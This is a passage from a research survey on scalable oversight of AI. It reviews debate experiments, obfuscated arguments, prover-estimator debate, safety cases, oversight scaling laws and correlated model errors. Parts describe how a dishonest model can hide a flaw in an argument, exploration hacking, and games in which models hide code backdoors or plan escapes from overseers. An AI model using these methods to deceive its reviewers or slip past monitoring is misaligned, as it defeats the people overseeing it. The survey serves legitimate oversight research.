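Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' skill. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive, without any information about which answer was right. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. This is the best evidence for the hope that debate will work better as models improve, even if a single adviser becomes more dangerous.

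In both studies, the debaters' advantage came from knowing more rather than reasoning better. Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that debate did little on these tasks for judges who could answer the question themselves, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

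### Judges who already have an opinion

Science-fiction stories also help experimenters because no judge has an opinion about them beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead used 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources that the judges could not see. Debate and consultancy had 448 sessions each.

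| Judges | Consultancy: before → after, % | Debate: before → after, % |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Mainstream views | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Sceptical views | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |

Debate's advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. Among people with mainstream views, debate helped largely by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge gave in about half the time. A reviewer who suspects that the migration lost customers could face the same pressure from an agent defending its own work, and an opponent arguing against the agent would give her some protection.

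The result also depends on the comparison condition. The consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so debate's advantage over it does not show that debate would beat ordinary advice from a model that is usually right.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In their version of consultancy, the solver argues for its own solution, so no model has to defend an answer it believes is false. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acts as critic and may agree or disagree with the solution. In both setups, the judge sees the full problem and solution.

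Judges were scored with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 0.140, 0.140 and 0.157 for three pairs of models and made no detectable difference for the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer incorrect solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones. When a judge decides whether work can go ahead, approving incorrect work is usually the worse mistake.

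Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also checked the critic's objections, for example by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. One judge, a small OpenAI model, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

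Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the effect depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, one of the gains fell from 0.140 to 0.073. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests checking whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says, before relying on debate.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended a solution of its own, did not help. The judges therefore gained from one independent check of the solution, and the back-and-forth that gives debate its name added nothing measurable. (Irving and colleagues expected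 later rounds to matter, and they may still do so in training, which this experiment didn't cover.)

### Letting the debaters agree

Debaters with fixed positions can't concede, even when their opponent is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets debaters concede. In each round, the two models look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

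The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one had been right. The figures are averages across two pairs of strong models and two weak judges.

| Method | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| The better strong model alone | 64.6 |

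Picking one of the two strong models' answers at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore left these judges unable to tell which model was right, although they did far better than they could alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate without improving the judge, because in practice the strong models decided the answers. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and a judge whose behaviour the researchers tracked accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

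This is risky at a gate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and they warn that two models may settle on the same wrong answer.

The advantage also disappeared with better judges. When the judges for one pair of strong models were grouped by how well they did alone, the weakest group did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, and the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. A competent reviewer should probably see the disagreement itself. The search for a crux would still be useful to her if the two models reported the log entry on which they differ instead of settling the matter themselves.

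### People and models as judges of the same debates

In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and neither had a hidden text to quote from. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again.

The study had 507 human participants in five groups. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people). In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate, because the main group started unusually low. The other four groups started between 50% and 52%, and a group that starts below chance by bad luck will tend to recover. Three groups answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and together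 they improved by about ten points. That is still better than the consultancy result, but people were right less than 60% of the time on a question with two options.

Combining individual answers from small groups in a confidence-weighted vote helped somewhat, raising accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting the participants discuss the debate among themselves made almost no difference.

The title says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgements, but the results are more mixed than that.

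| Model judge | Before debate, % | After debate, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the small Gemma model's collapse are clearly more than chance. Most of the models already knew the subject, so they could learn little from a debate. The researchers also instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. In that setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from debate and Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing.

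Debate improved people's accuracy more than it improved most models', but all the models in the table except Gemma were right far more often than people, both before and after the debate. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 directly would have produced more correct answers to these questions than showing people a debate. The argument for human judges depends on cases where nobody can trust the model's own answer.

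### Why the results differ

Debate helped most when the judge lacked a particular fact that one of the debaters could produce and the judge could recognise as genuine. The hidden stories met all these conditions. In the programming problems nothing was hidden, but a critic could point to an input that broke the program, and a capable judge could check it.

The benefit disappears when any of the conditions fails. The time-limited readers in the 2022 studies already had the story and the best quotations from it. Most of the models in Carro and colleagues' study already knew the answer. The weak judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment received long technical arguments and could not verify any step, so they guessed between two experts. This last case is the most worrying for scalable oversight because it most resembles a person supervising a model that reasons far better than she does.

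Debate can therefore make up for a judge's lack of skill only as far as it makes a hard judgement easy. In the theory, it always does, because perfect debaters continue until the judge can check the disputed step. Real debates last a few rounds and often end before that. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a third of the judges' mistakes in debates between people involved ending the debate too soon, either after one round or straight after the judge changed their mind.

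### Quotations or opposition

A company could give judges verified quotations without holding a debate, so it matters whether the quotations or the arguments produce the gains. Several results suggest it is the quotations. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, quotations raised accuracy, and adding arguments did not raise it further. When Khan and colleagues removed parts of the transcripts, model judges did best with quotations alone. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, one round of opposing analyses did not help the raters.

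The amount of quotation can't fully explain why judges do better with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more of the story than their debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet judges still did worse with the consultants. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence without being asked.

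These findings are consistent if opposition helps mainly by determining which quotations the judge sees. The transcripts that Khan and colleagues stripped down to quotations still contained passages chosen by two opponents. If so, opposition helps by improving coverage of the evidence, and the speeches around the quotations may add little or even do harm.

Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment would have to give judges the same number of verified quotations from the same source, chosen by either one neutral model or two opposing ones, without any arguments. It would also need cases where one decisive passage is easy to miss. Opposition improves coverage but doesn't guarantee it. In 46% of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

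### From a weak judge to a strong interpreter

Most of these studies pair strong debaters with a weak judge, but a database engineer reviewing the migration may be using cheap models. Elasky and colleagues came closest to testing her situation. They kept their programming debates unchanged and replaced the judge with a model as strong as the debaters.

| What the judge saw | Weaker judge (macro-F1) | Stronger judge (macro-F1) |
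|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The solution and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and the critic's first statement | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 with the stronger judge, which could find most of the errors unaided and so had less need of the critic. A critic weaker than the judge would presumably add even less, so an engineer would gain little from asking a cheap model whether the migration succeeded.

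That experiment, however, gave the judge a problem short enough to read in full. The engineer can't read the whole log, so she is more like the human judges in the hidden-story experiments, who read well but couldn't see the text. A challenger can help her just by finding an entry she would not otherwise have seen, even if it reasons no better than she does. She also has an advantage over those judges, because she can look up each quotation in the log.

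It is uncertain how well a weak model would do as the challenger. In debates in 2023, GPT-4 produced little new evidence, and the judges gained nothing from having two copies of it. Today's cheap models are much more capable, but none of these experiments measured how often they find a decisive entry in a long log. A company could measure this by running both models on past migrations with known faults and counting the faults that the structuring model missed but the challenger found.

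If the challenger passes that test, the reviewer needs only a small part of the debate protocol. For each claim in the evidence record, the challenger, a second model, searches the whole log for entries that count against the claim, without seeing the first model's reasons. The reviewer then reads the challenger's verified quotations next to the supporting ones. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that she can skip the rebuttals. She should decide the verdict herself, and if the challenger finds nothing, she should treat that as only weak evidence that no such entries exist.

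## Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A challenger helps the reviewer by finding the log entry that refutes the case for the migration. Sometimes, though, it may have good reason to think the case is wrong but be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) ran into this problem when they tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They had already found rules against several other tricks, such as ambiguous statements and evasive answers. But a dishonest debater could still use an obfuscated argument, which both sides know contains an error that neither can find.

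### How to build one

A computer can quickly prove that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. To say which, she would need to know roughly how big the factors are, and nobody knows an efficient way to find this out for well-chosen numbers.

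Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either side can tell. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Exactly one is therefore false, and each is equally likely to be. Splitting both again in the same way gives four statements, and seven rounds give 128, each with less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

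The method is looser in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if her answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. The researchers built such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Their report therefore shows that people can build these arguments, but not how well hidden the flaws are or how often a model would make such arguments.

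### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a model claims that a data migration corrupted nothing, and supports the claim with 100 steps, one for each stage of the transfer. Ninety-nine of the steps are true and one is false. The challenger has learned from thousands of past migrations that runs with this pattern of retries usually corrupt some data, so it is confident that the claim is false. But it can't turn that experience into evidence the reviewer could check, and it can't identify the stage that went wrong. If the reviewer asks about any one step, the challenger can only answer that the step is 99% likely to be true.

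Random checks are as poor at finding one false step in an argument as at finding one decisive log entry. Checking ten steps out of 100 gives only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. Passed checks are also weak evidence that the argument is sound. If a sound argument and one with a single flaw were equally likely at the start, ten passed checks raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 53%, and fifty raise it to 67%.

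Even if she examines all 100 steps, she must be extremely accurate to tell whether the argument is sound. A reviewer who judges each step correctly 98% of the time will find fault with about two steps of a sound argument. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

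She can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. An expert may reach an answer quickly using concepts and instincts built up over years, but an argument a layperson can follow can't rely on them. A rule against long arguments would also let a challenger block any sound but complicated work by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

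The honest debater could try to argue that nobody would be able to spot an error in her opponent's steps, so the failure to find one is not evidence that the steps are correct. This might work when the argument depends on factoring a large number, which is well known to be hard. In physics, she may have only a feeling that her opponent's approach makes the problem messy. The researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for somebody to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

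### Evidence chains whose links all pass

An evidence record can fail in the same way. It might contain 100 accurate quotations, each with a 99% chance of supporting its claim, and still lead to a false conclusion. In the earlier arithmetic on compounding errors, mistakes were accidental. Here somebody has chosen the links so that one is sure to be wrong, and that can't be detected from a high pass rate on individual links.

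A model can produce an argument with a hidden flaw without being dishonest. In the discussion of the report, Barnes notes that amplification has an equivalent problem when the decomposition includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A structuring model that has to fill in every field may answer such questions with plausible guesses instead of marking the link as assumed.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing whether a debater can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. The opponent asks similar questions that it has constructed so that it already knows the answers. In the factoring example, it could multiply two primes of its choosing and ask a fresh copy of the first debater whether the product has factors in a given range. If the copy can't tell, the debater's claims about the original number are no evidence. It is hard to decide in general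 which questions count as similar, and the proposal fails in some cases. A company could still use the idea by corrupting a few records in a copy of the data and asking the structuring model whether that stage of the transfer went well.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The most direct repair requires an argument in which the honest side can check every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the players are two models and a human judge. The simplest version has three moves:

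1. The first model writes out all of its work, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The second model points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge examines only that step. The first model wins if the step is sound and loses if it isn't.

If each step has a definite answer, the side arguing for the truth can always win, even against an opponent with far more computing power. It needs only slightly more computation than the work itself. Obfuscation can't succeed, because the second model can predict what a person would say about every step in the transcript.

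People don't always give the same answer, so another version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out as badly flawed. It must estimate what share of human raters would agree, such as three quarters. If the second model objects, raters judge that study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate.

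This version requires that if the probability of each human judgement changes by no more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The protocol then accepts true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40%. Running it about 65 times and taking the majority verdict would bring both error rates down to around 5%.

The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the work. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would still need roughly 20 million opinions on the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and such a theorem is meant to show how requirements grow rather than to estimate what is needed in practice.

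The larger drawback is the length of the transcript. A model may solve a problem in a few steps, using shortcuts learned from vast amounts of data, but an argument that people can judge could be far too long to write out. For a large change to a program, the model would have to document why every piece of the code works.

The first model can write much less if it expands only the disputed step. If an argument has 1,000 steps in the model's own terms, and each would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify, the first model writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this brings back the original problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the first model can fill its short argument with answers that neither model knows to be right or wrong, and the second can't tell which one to dispute.

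### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second model has to do. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. The players are a prover, which argues for an answer, an estimator, and a human who judges one small claim at the end. A debate goes as follows:

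1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
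5. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover first gets a small reward that increases with how much the estimator agrees with its answer. In every round, the prover also gains if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with the estimator's previous one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces the new probabilities. The rewards are larger in later rounds, so that an estimator caught lying at the end loses more than it gained from lying earlier.

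The estimator can respond to the hundred-step argument by saying that the main claim is false and that exactly one step is wrong, with a 1% chance that it is any given step. The prover must then point to a step where that estimate is mistaken. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't expect to gain anything by picking one. The prover is therefore the one held back by not knowing where the flaw is, whereas in ordinary debate it is the challenger.

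The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can earn at least a fixed minimum reward if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. It also guarantees that if a prover often gives wrong answers, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward below that minimum, even when the argument is obfuscated or unstable.

### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most

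ρ × ε,

no matter how the errors coincide. A small ρ means a stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 80 of 120 studies do. Twenty of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random 20 of the 80 are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certainly wrong. The conclusion's probability of error is four times that of each favourable study, so ρ is 4.

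In the hundred-step argument, every step has to hold. Even if all the steps are true, a judge who gives each one a 1% chance of being false will be certain the conclusion is wrong, provided that the judge thinks no two steps could be false together. So ρ is 100.

The table applies the reward rule to show how this affects a debate. The prover splits the claim once, and the estimator marks the main claim as false, spreading the doubt evenly over the steps or favourable studies. The protocol is set for arguments with ρ of at most 4, so an honest prover should receive a reward of at least 1/4², or 0.0625.

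| The prover's argument | Estimator's probability for each part | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 necessary steps, one false, nobody knows which | 99% | 0 |
| 100 necessary steps, all true | 99% | 0.01 |
| 80 sound studies out of 120 favour the drug | 75% | 0.25 |

The estimator plays the first two cases identically, and both rewards fall short of the minimum. **Prover-estimator debate therefore rejects true claims when the only known arguments for them are unstable.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. An approval gate that used the protocol would fail to approve some sound work.

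With ρ set to 100, the protocol would accept the true hundred-step argument, but the minimum reward would fall to 1 in 10,000, and training would have to detect differences that small. Splitting the steps into ten groups of ten doesn't help, because ρ is 10 at each of the two levels and the factors multiply to 100. For arguments in which every step must hold, the protocol is therefore no more efficient than picking steps at random.

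Stable arguments can provide a usable training signal in far fewer debates than following random paths would take. If a model splits a claim into ten parts at each of three levels, a random path finds a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. If ρ is 4 at every level, a usable signal takes on the order of 4³, or 64, debates.

The prover needs only one stable argument, even if it also knows unstable ones. In the migration, defending the transfer stage by stage is unstable, but directly comparing all the customer numbers shows in one step whether any records are missing. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using enough overlapping tests that doubt about any one matters little. They also suggest that machine-checked proofs might be used for subclaims that need exact reasoning, and prover-estimator debate for the rest.

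Some conclusions may have no stable argument. The migration's ten requirements must all hold, so the final step has a ρ of 10 however well the evidence supports each one. She can check ten requirements one by one, but the same structure with thousands of them would be a serious problem.

The guarantee has limits besides stability. It concerns average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict on a particular case. The estimator has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, which is 1,024 for ten subclaims and over a million for twenty, and the bound on its computation grows faster still. (The table leaves out this computation to keep the example simple.) The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

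An earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main proof. The July 2026 version fixes it with a new definition of stability, based on the probability of each subclaim on its own instead of its probability given the others.

### Protocols with one prover

Debate assumes that two models have similar abilities and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues wanted protocols that work when nobody can trust either model. Their most efficient protocol for robust tasks has one model and a verifier who can consult people:

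1. The model carries out a written procedure and lists every question that called for human judgement, with the answer it used. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
2. It uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that the answers on the list lead to its conclusion.
3. The verifier picks random items from the list, and people answer the same questions. Any disagreement leads to rejection.

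As in the earlier example, suppose a wrong conclusion needs more than 5% of the answers to be wrong. The protocol makes 40 random checks, which all miss the wrong answers about 13% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance. The guarantee covers only models that lack the computing power to cheat by breaking the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give slower protocols without that restriction.

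These protocols don't need an opponent to find a flaw, but they can't handle an argument with one false step in a hundred. They also require the verifier to have the full procedure and lack only the time to carry it out. Nobody has such a procedure for deciding whether 300 retries point to a failing disk, and Chen and colleagues leave tasks like this as an open problem.

A second method handles conclusions that depend on every answer, but it works only if the answers come from a polynomial of limited degree, such as a database that has been converted into one. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so a false one will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random point, and the verifier needs to look up only one value. No such form is known for human judgement.

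Guan and colleagues avoid the cryptography by rewinding the model to a saved state, so the guarantee holds even against a model with unlimited computing power. It fails if the model can store notes somewhere that rewinding doesn't reset, so an agent with access to files or a network would need strict isolation.

Protocols with one prover and two provers differ less than they seem to. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a one-prover protocol with the same guarantees, since the judge could run that opponent herself as part of her checks. The difference is that debate assumes she has an opponent she can trust, an assumption Chen and colleagues set out to avoid.

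### What a safety case must still show

To show that a particular model is safe to use, developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. A theorem about debate doesn't show this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, breaks a claim about an AI system's safety into subclaims and requires developers to answer the reasons each inference might fail.

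Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about this work at the UK AI Security Institute, separates what theory can supply from what needs evidence. Theory should show that the debate game rewards honesty once training has settled, meaning that neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt at this part. Developers would then have to show several things about the actual model:

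- **Training has settled.** A reward curve that has levelled off is weak evidence, because the model might have avoided trying some behaviours so that training never rewarded them. Pfau calls this exploration hacking, and says that researchers are far from being able to rule it out.
- **Nearby cases are safe too.** The model might behave well on the questions in its training and badly on slightly different ones.
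- **Repeated use is safe.** Each answer might be acceptable on its own while the answers together steer a project in one direction.

The last item also applies to a structuring model. A reviewer might approve 50 migrations because each record looked reasonable, without noticing that every record left out the same kind of warning. To catch this, she would need to compare records over time as well as check each one.

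Prover-estimator debate needs evidence that real arguments are stable, and single-prover protocols need evidence that real tasks are robust. Both need human judgements without large systematic errors. The safety case is itself an unstable argument because all of these conditions must hold together.

The 2025 sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the approach more broadly. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. AI alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify deploying a system that already exists, by which point it is harder to act on what the case reveals.

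### Few experimental tests

Hardly anyone has tested these protocols in practice. A computer has checked one of the proofs for doubly-efficient debate, but this confirms only the mathematics, not the assumptions about models and people. Chen and colleagues list experiments as future work, including testing which realistic tasks are robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the use of their protocol in training the central empirical question, and offer recommendations rather than results. The debate experiments with judges described earlier used neither complete transcripts nor an estimator.

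Guan and colleagues wanted to compare their single-prover protocol with others that allow for human judgement, but found that nobody had implemented one. They tested their own protocol on majority votes by an image classifier, measuring the computation and time it took. On the largest cases, the model needed about 60 times as much computation as the task itself, and the verifier saved time only on cases with more than about seven million answers. It should save time on smaller cases if each answer takes longer to obtain, as a person's would. But the researchers had selected images for which the majority was robust, and every model in the test was honest. They also note that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by sampling about as many answers.

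A study of obfuscation could start with a simpler test than a full protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having two models read an argument step by step and estimate the probability that each step is true. Researchers could try this on long arguments, half of them sound and half with one hidden flaw, and check whether the probabilities differ between the two groups. If they don't, a reviewer couldn't use them to tell sound arguments from flawed ones.

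## Stronger models, shared errors and training against the checker

A review process has to work on future agents as well as today's. The agent that runs the next migration may be far more capable than the models checking it, and those models may make the same mistakes it does. A structuring model trained on reviewers' decisions may also learn that reviewers approve reassuring records more often than accurate ones.

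### When the agent outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Language models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. The win rates gave every model two Elo scores, one for each role. Elo is the rating system that chess players use. If the overseer scores G and the opponent H, the overseer wins with probability

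1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal scores give the overseer an even chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 1 chance in 11.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise steadily with general ability, and level off once play is nearly perfect. What matters for oversight is which role gains more from extra ability. In debate, stronger models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In a game about hidden malicious code, stronger attackers did much better and stronger overseers hardly improved. (The attackers mostly improved by writing more backdoors that worked, not by hiding them better.)

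The table gives the estimated success rates when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player among six | 13.5 |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4 |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%.

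These estimates already assume the best possible chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step has a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. The next table applies the formula to a total gap of 800 points, assuming that a point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

| Overseer's lead over an equally able opponent | One step, % | Two steps, % | Four steps, % |
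|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 400 points | 9 | 25 | 33 |
| 800 points | 50 | 83 | 88 |

A chain therefore helps only when the game already favours the overseer. Without a lead, extra steps just add chances to fail.

The percentages are weak evidence about real reviews. The models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and the wargame tested whether a model could describe an escape rather than carry one out. Engels and colleagues ran games only for single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains of steps. They assumed the steps were independent, although an overseer corrupted at one step could weaken all the later ones. None of the games gave the overseer an evidence record or a person to consult.

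The finding about leads is more useful. A program that matches quotations to a log works equally well however capable the agent is, as long as the agent can't alter the log, so this part of the division gives the reviewer a lead that doesn't shrink. Coverage, however, may shrink, because a more capable agent may do more work, produce a longer log and fail in ways that neither the structuring model nor the reviewer knows to look for.

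### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model can catch only the errors it doesn't share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

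In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity rose with capability across 130 models. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose two models each get 90% of true-or-false questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they still agree on 82% of the questions. If they instead agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

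They also tested nine models as judges of other models' written answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. A structuring model from the same family as the agent may likewise rate the agent's mistakes as reasonable.

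These studies cover models from early 2025 or before, and mostly use multiple-choice questions. Newer studies also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent votes.

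Any such panel is limited by how often all its members fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, so no method of voting or choosing which model to trust could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so the true ceiling may be higher. As in the example of the ten safety reports, the average correlation between pairs understated the risk of all failing together, implying a rate of about 2% when the observed rate was 5%.

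### A different family or a better model

One response is to pick a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second read the answer. They recorded how improbable each word was according to the second model, on the theory that an improbable answer is more likely to be wrong. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions from the sandwiching experiment, a randomly chosen wrong answer was rated more improbable than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. Ranking answers by the first model's own uncertainty gave 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

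On MMLU, a checker much more accurate than the first model did no better than one slightly more accurate, and some of the best results came from pairing models of the same size from different families. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, pairs with a large gap in accuracy scored 78% and pairs with a small gap scored 59%, probably because a checker of similar ability lacks many of the same facts as the first model.

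Models of the same size can still differ in accuracy. In the most successful same-sized pair, the checker answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, while the model it checked answered 56% correctly. The checker was at least as accurate as the other model in every pair, so the experiment can't show whether a weak structuring model could check a strong agent this way. The largest models had only about eight billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models.

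How the company uses the second model also matters. Asking it directly whether the answer was correct worked barely better than chance on MMLU and TriviaQA. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers took more computing but worked better, especially on school mathematics, where it scored 90% against 62% for the surprise measure. This suggests it is better for a second structuring model to build its own record than to approve the first one's.

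A follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague is less encouraging about different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

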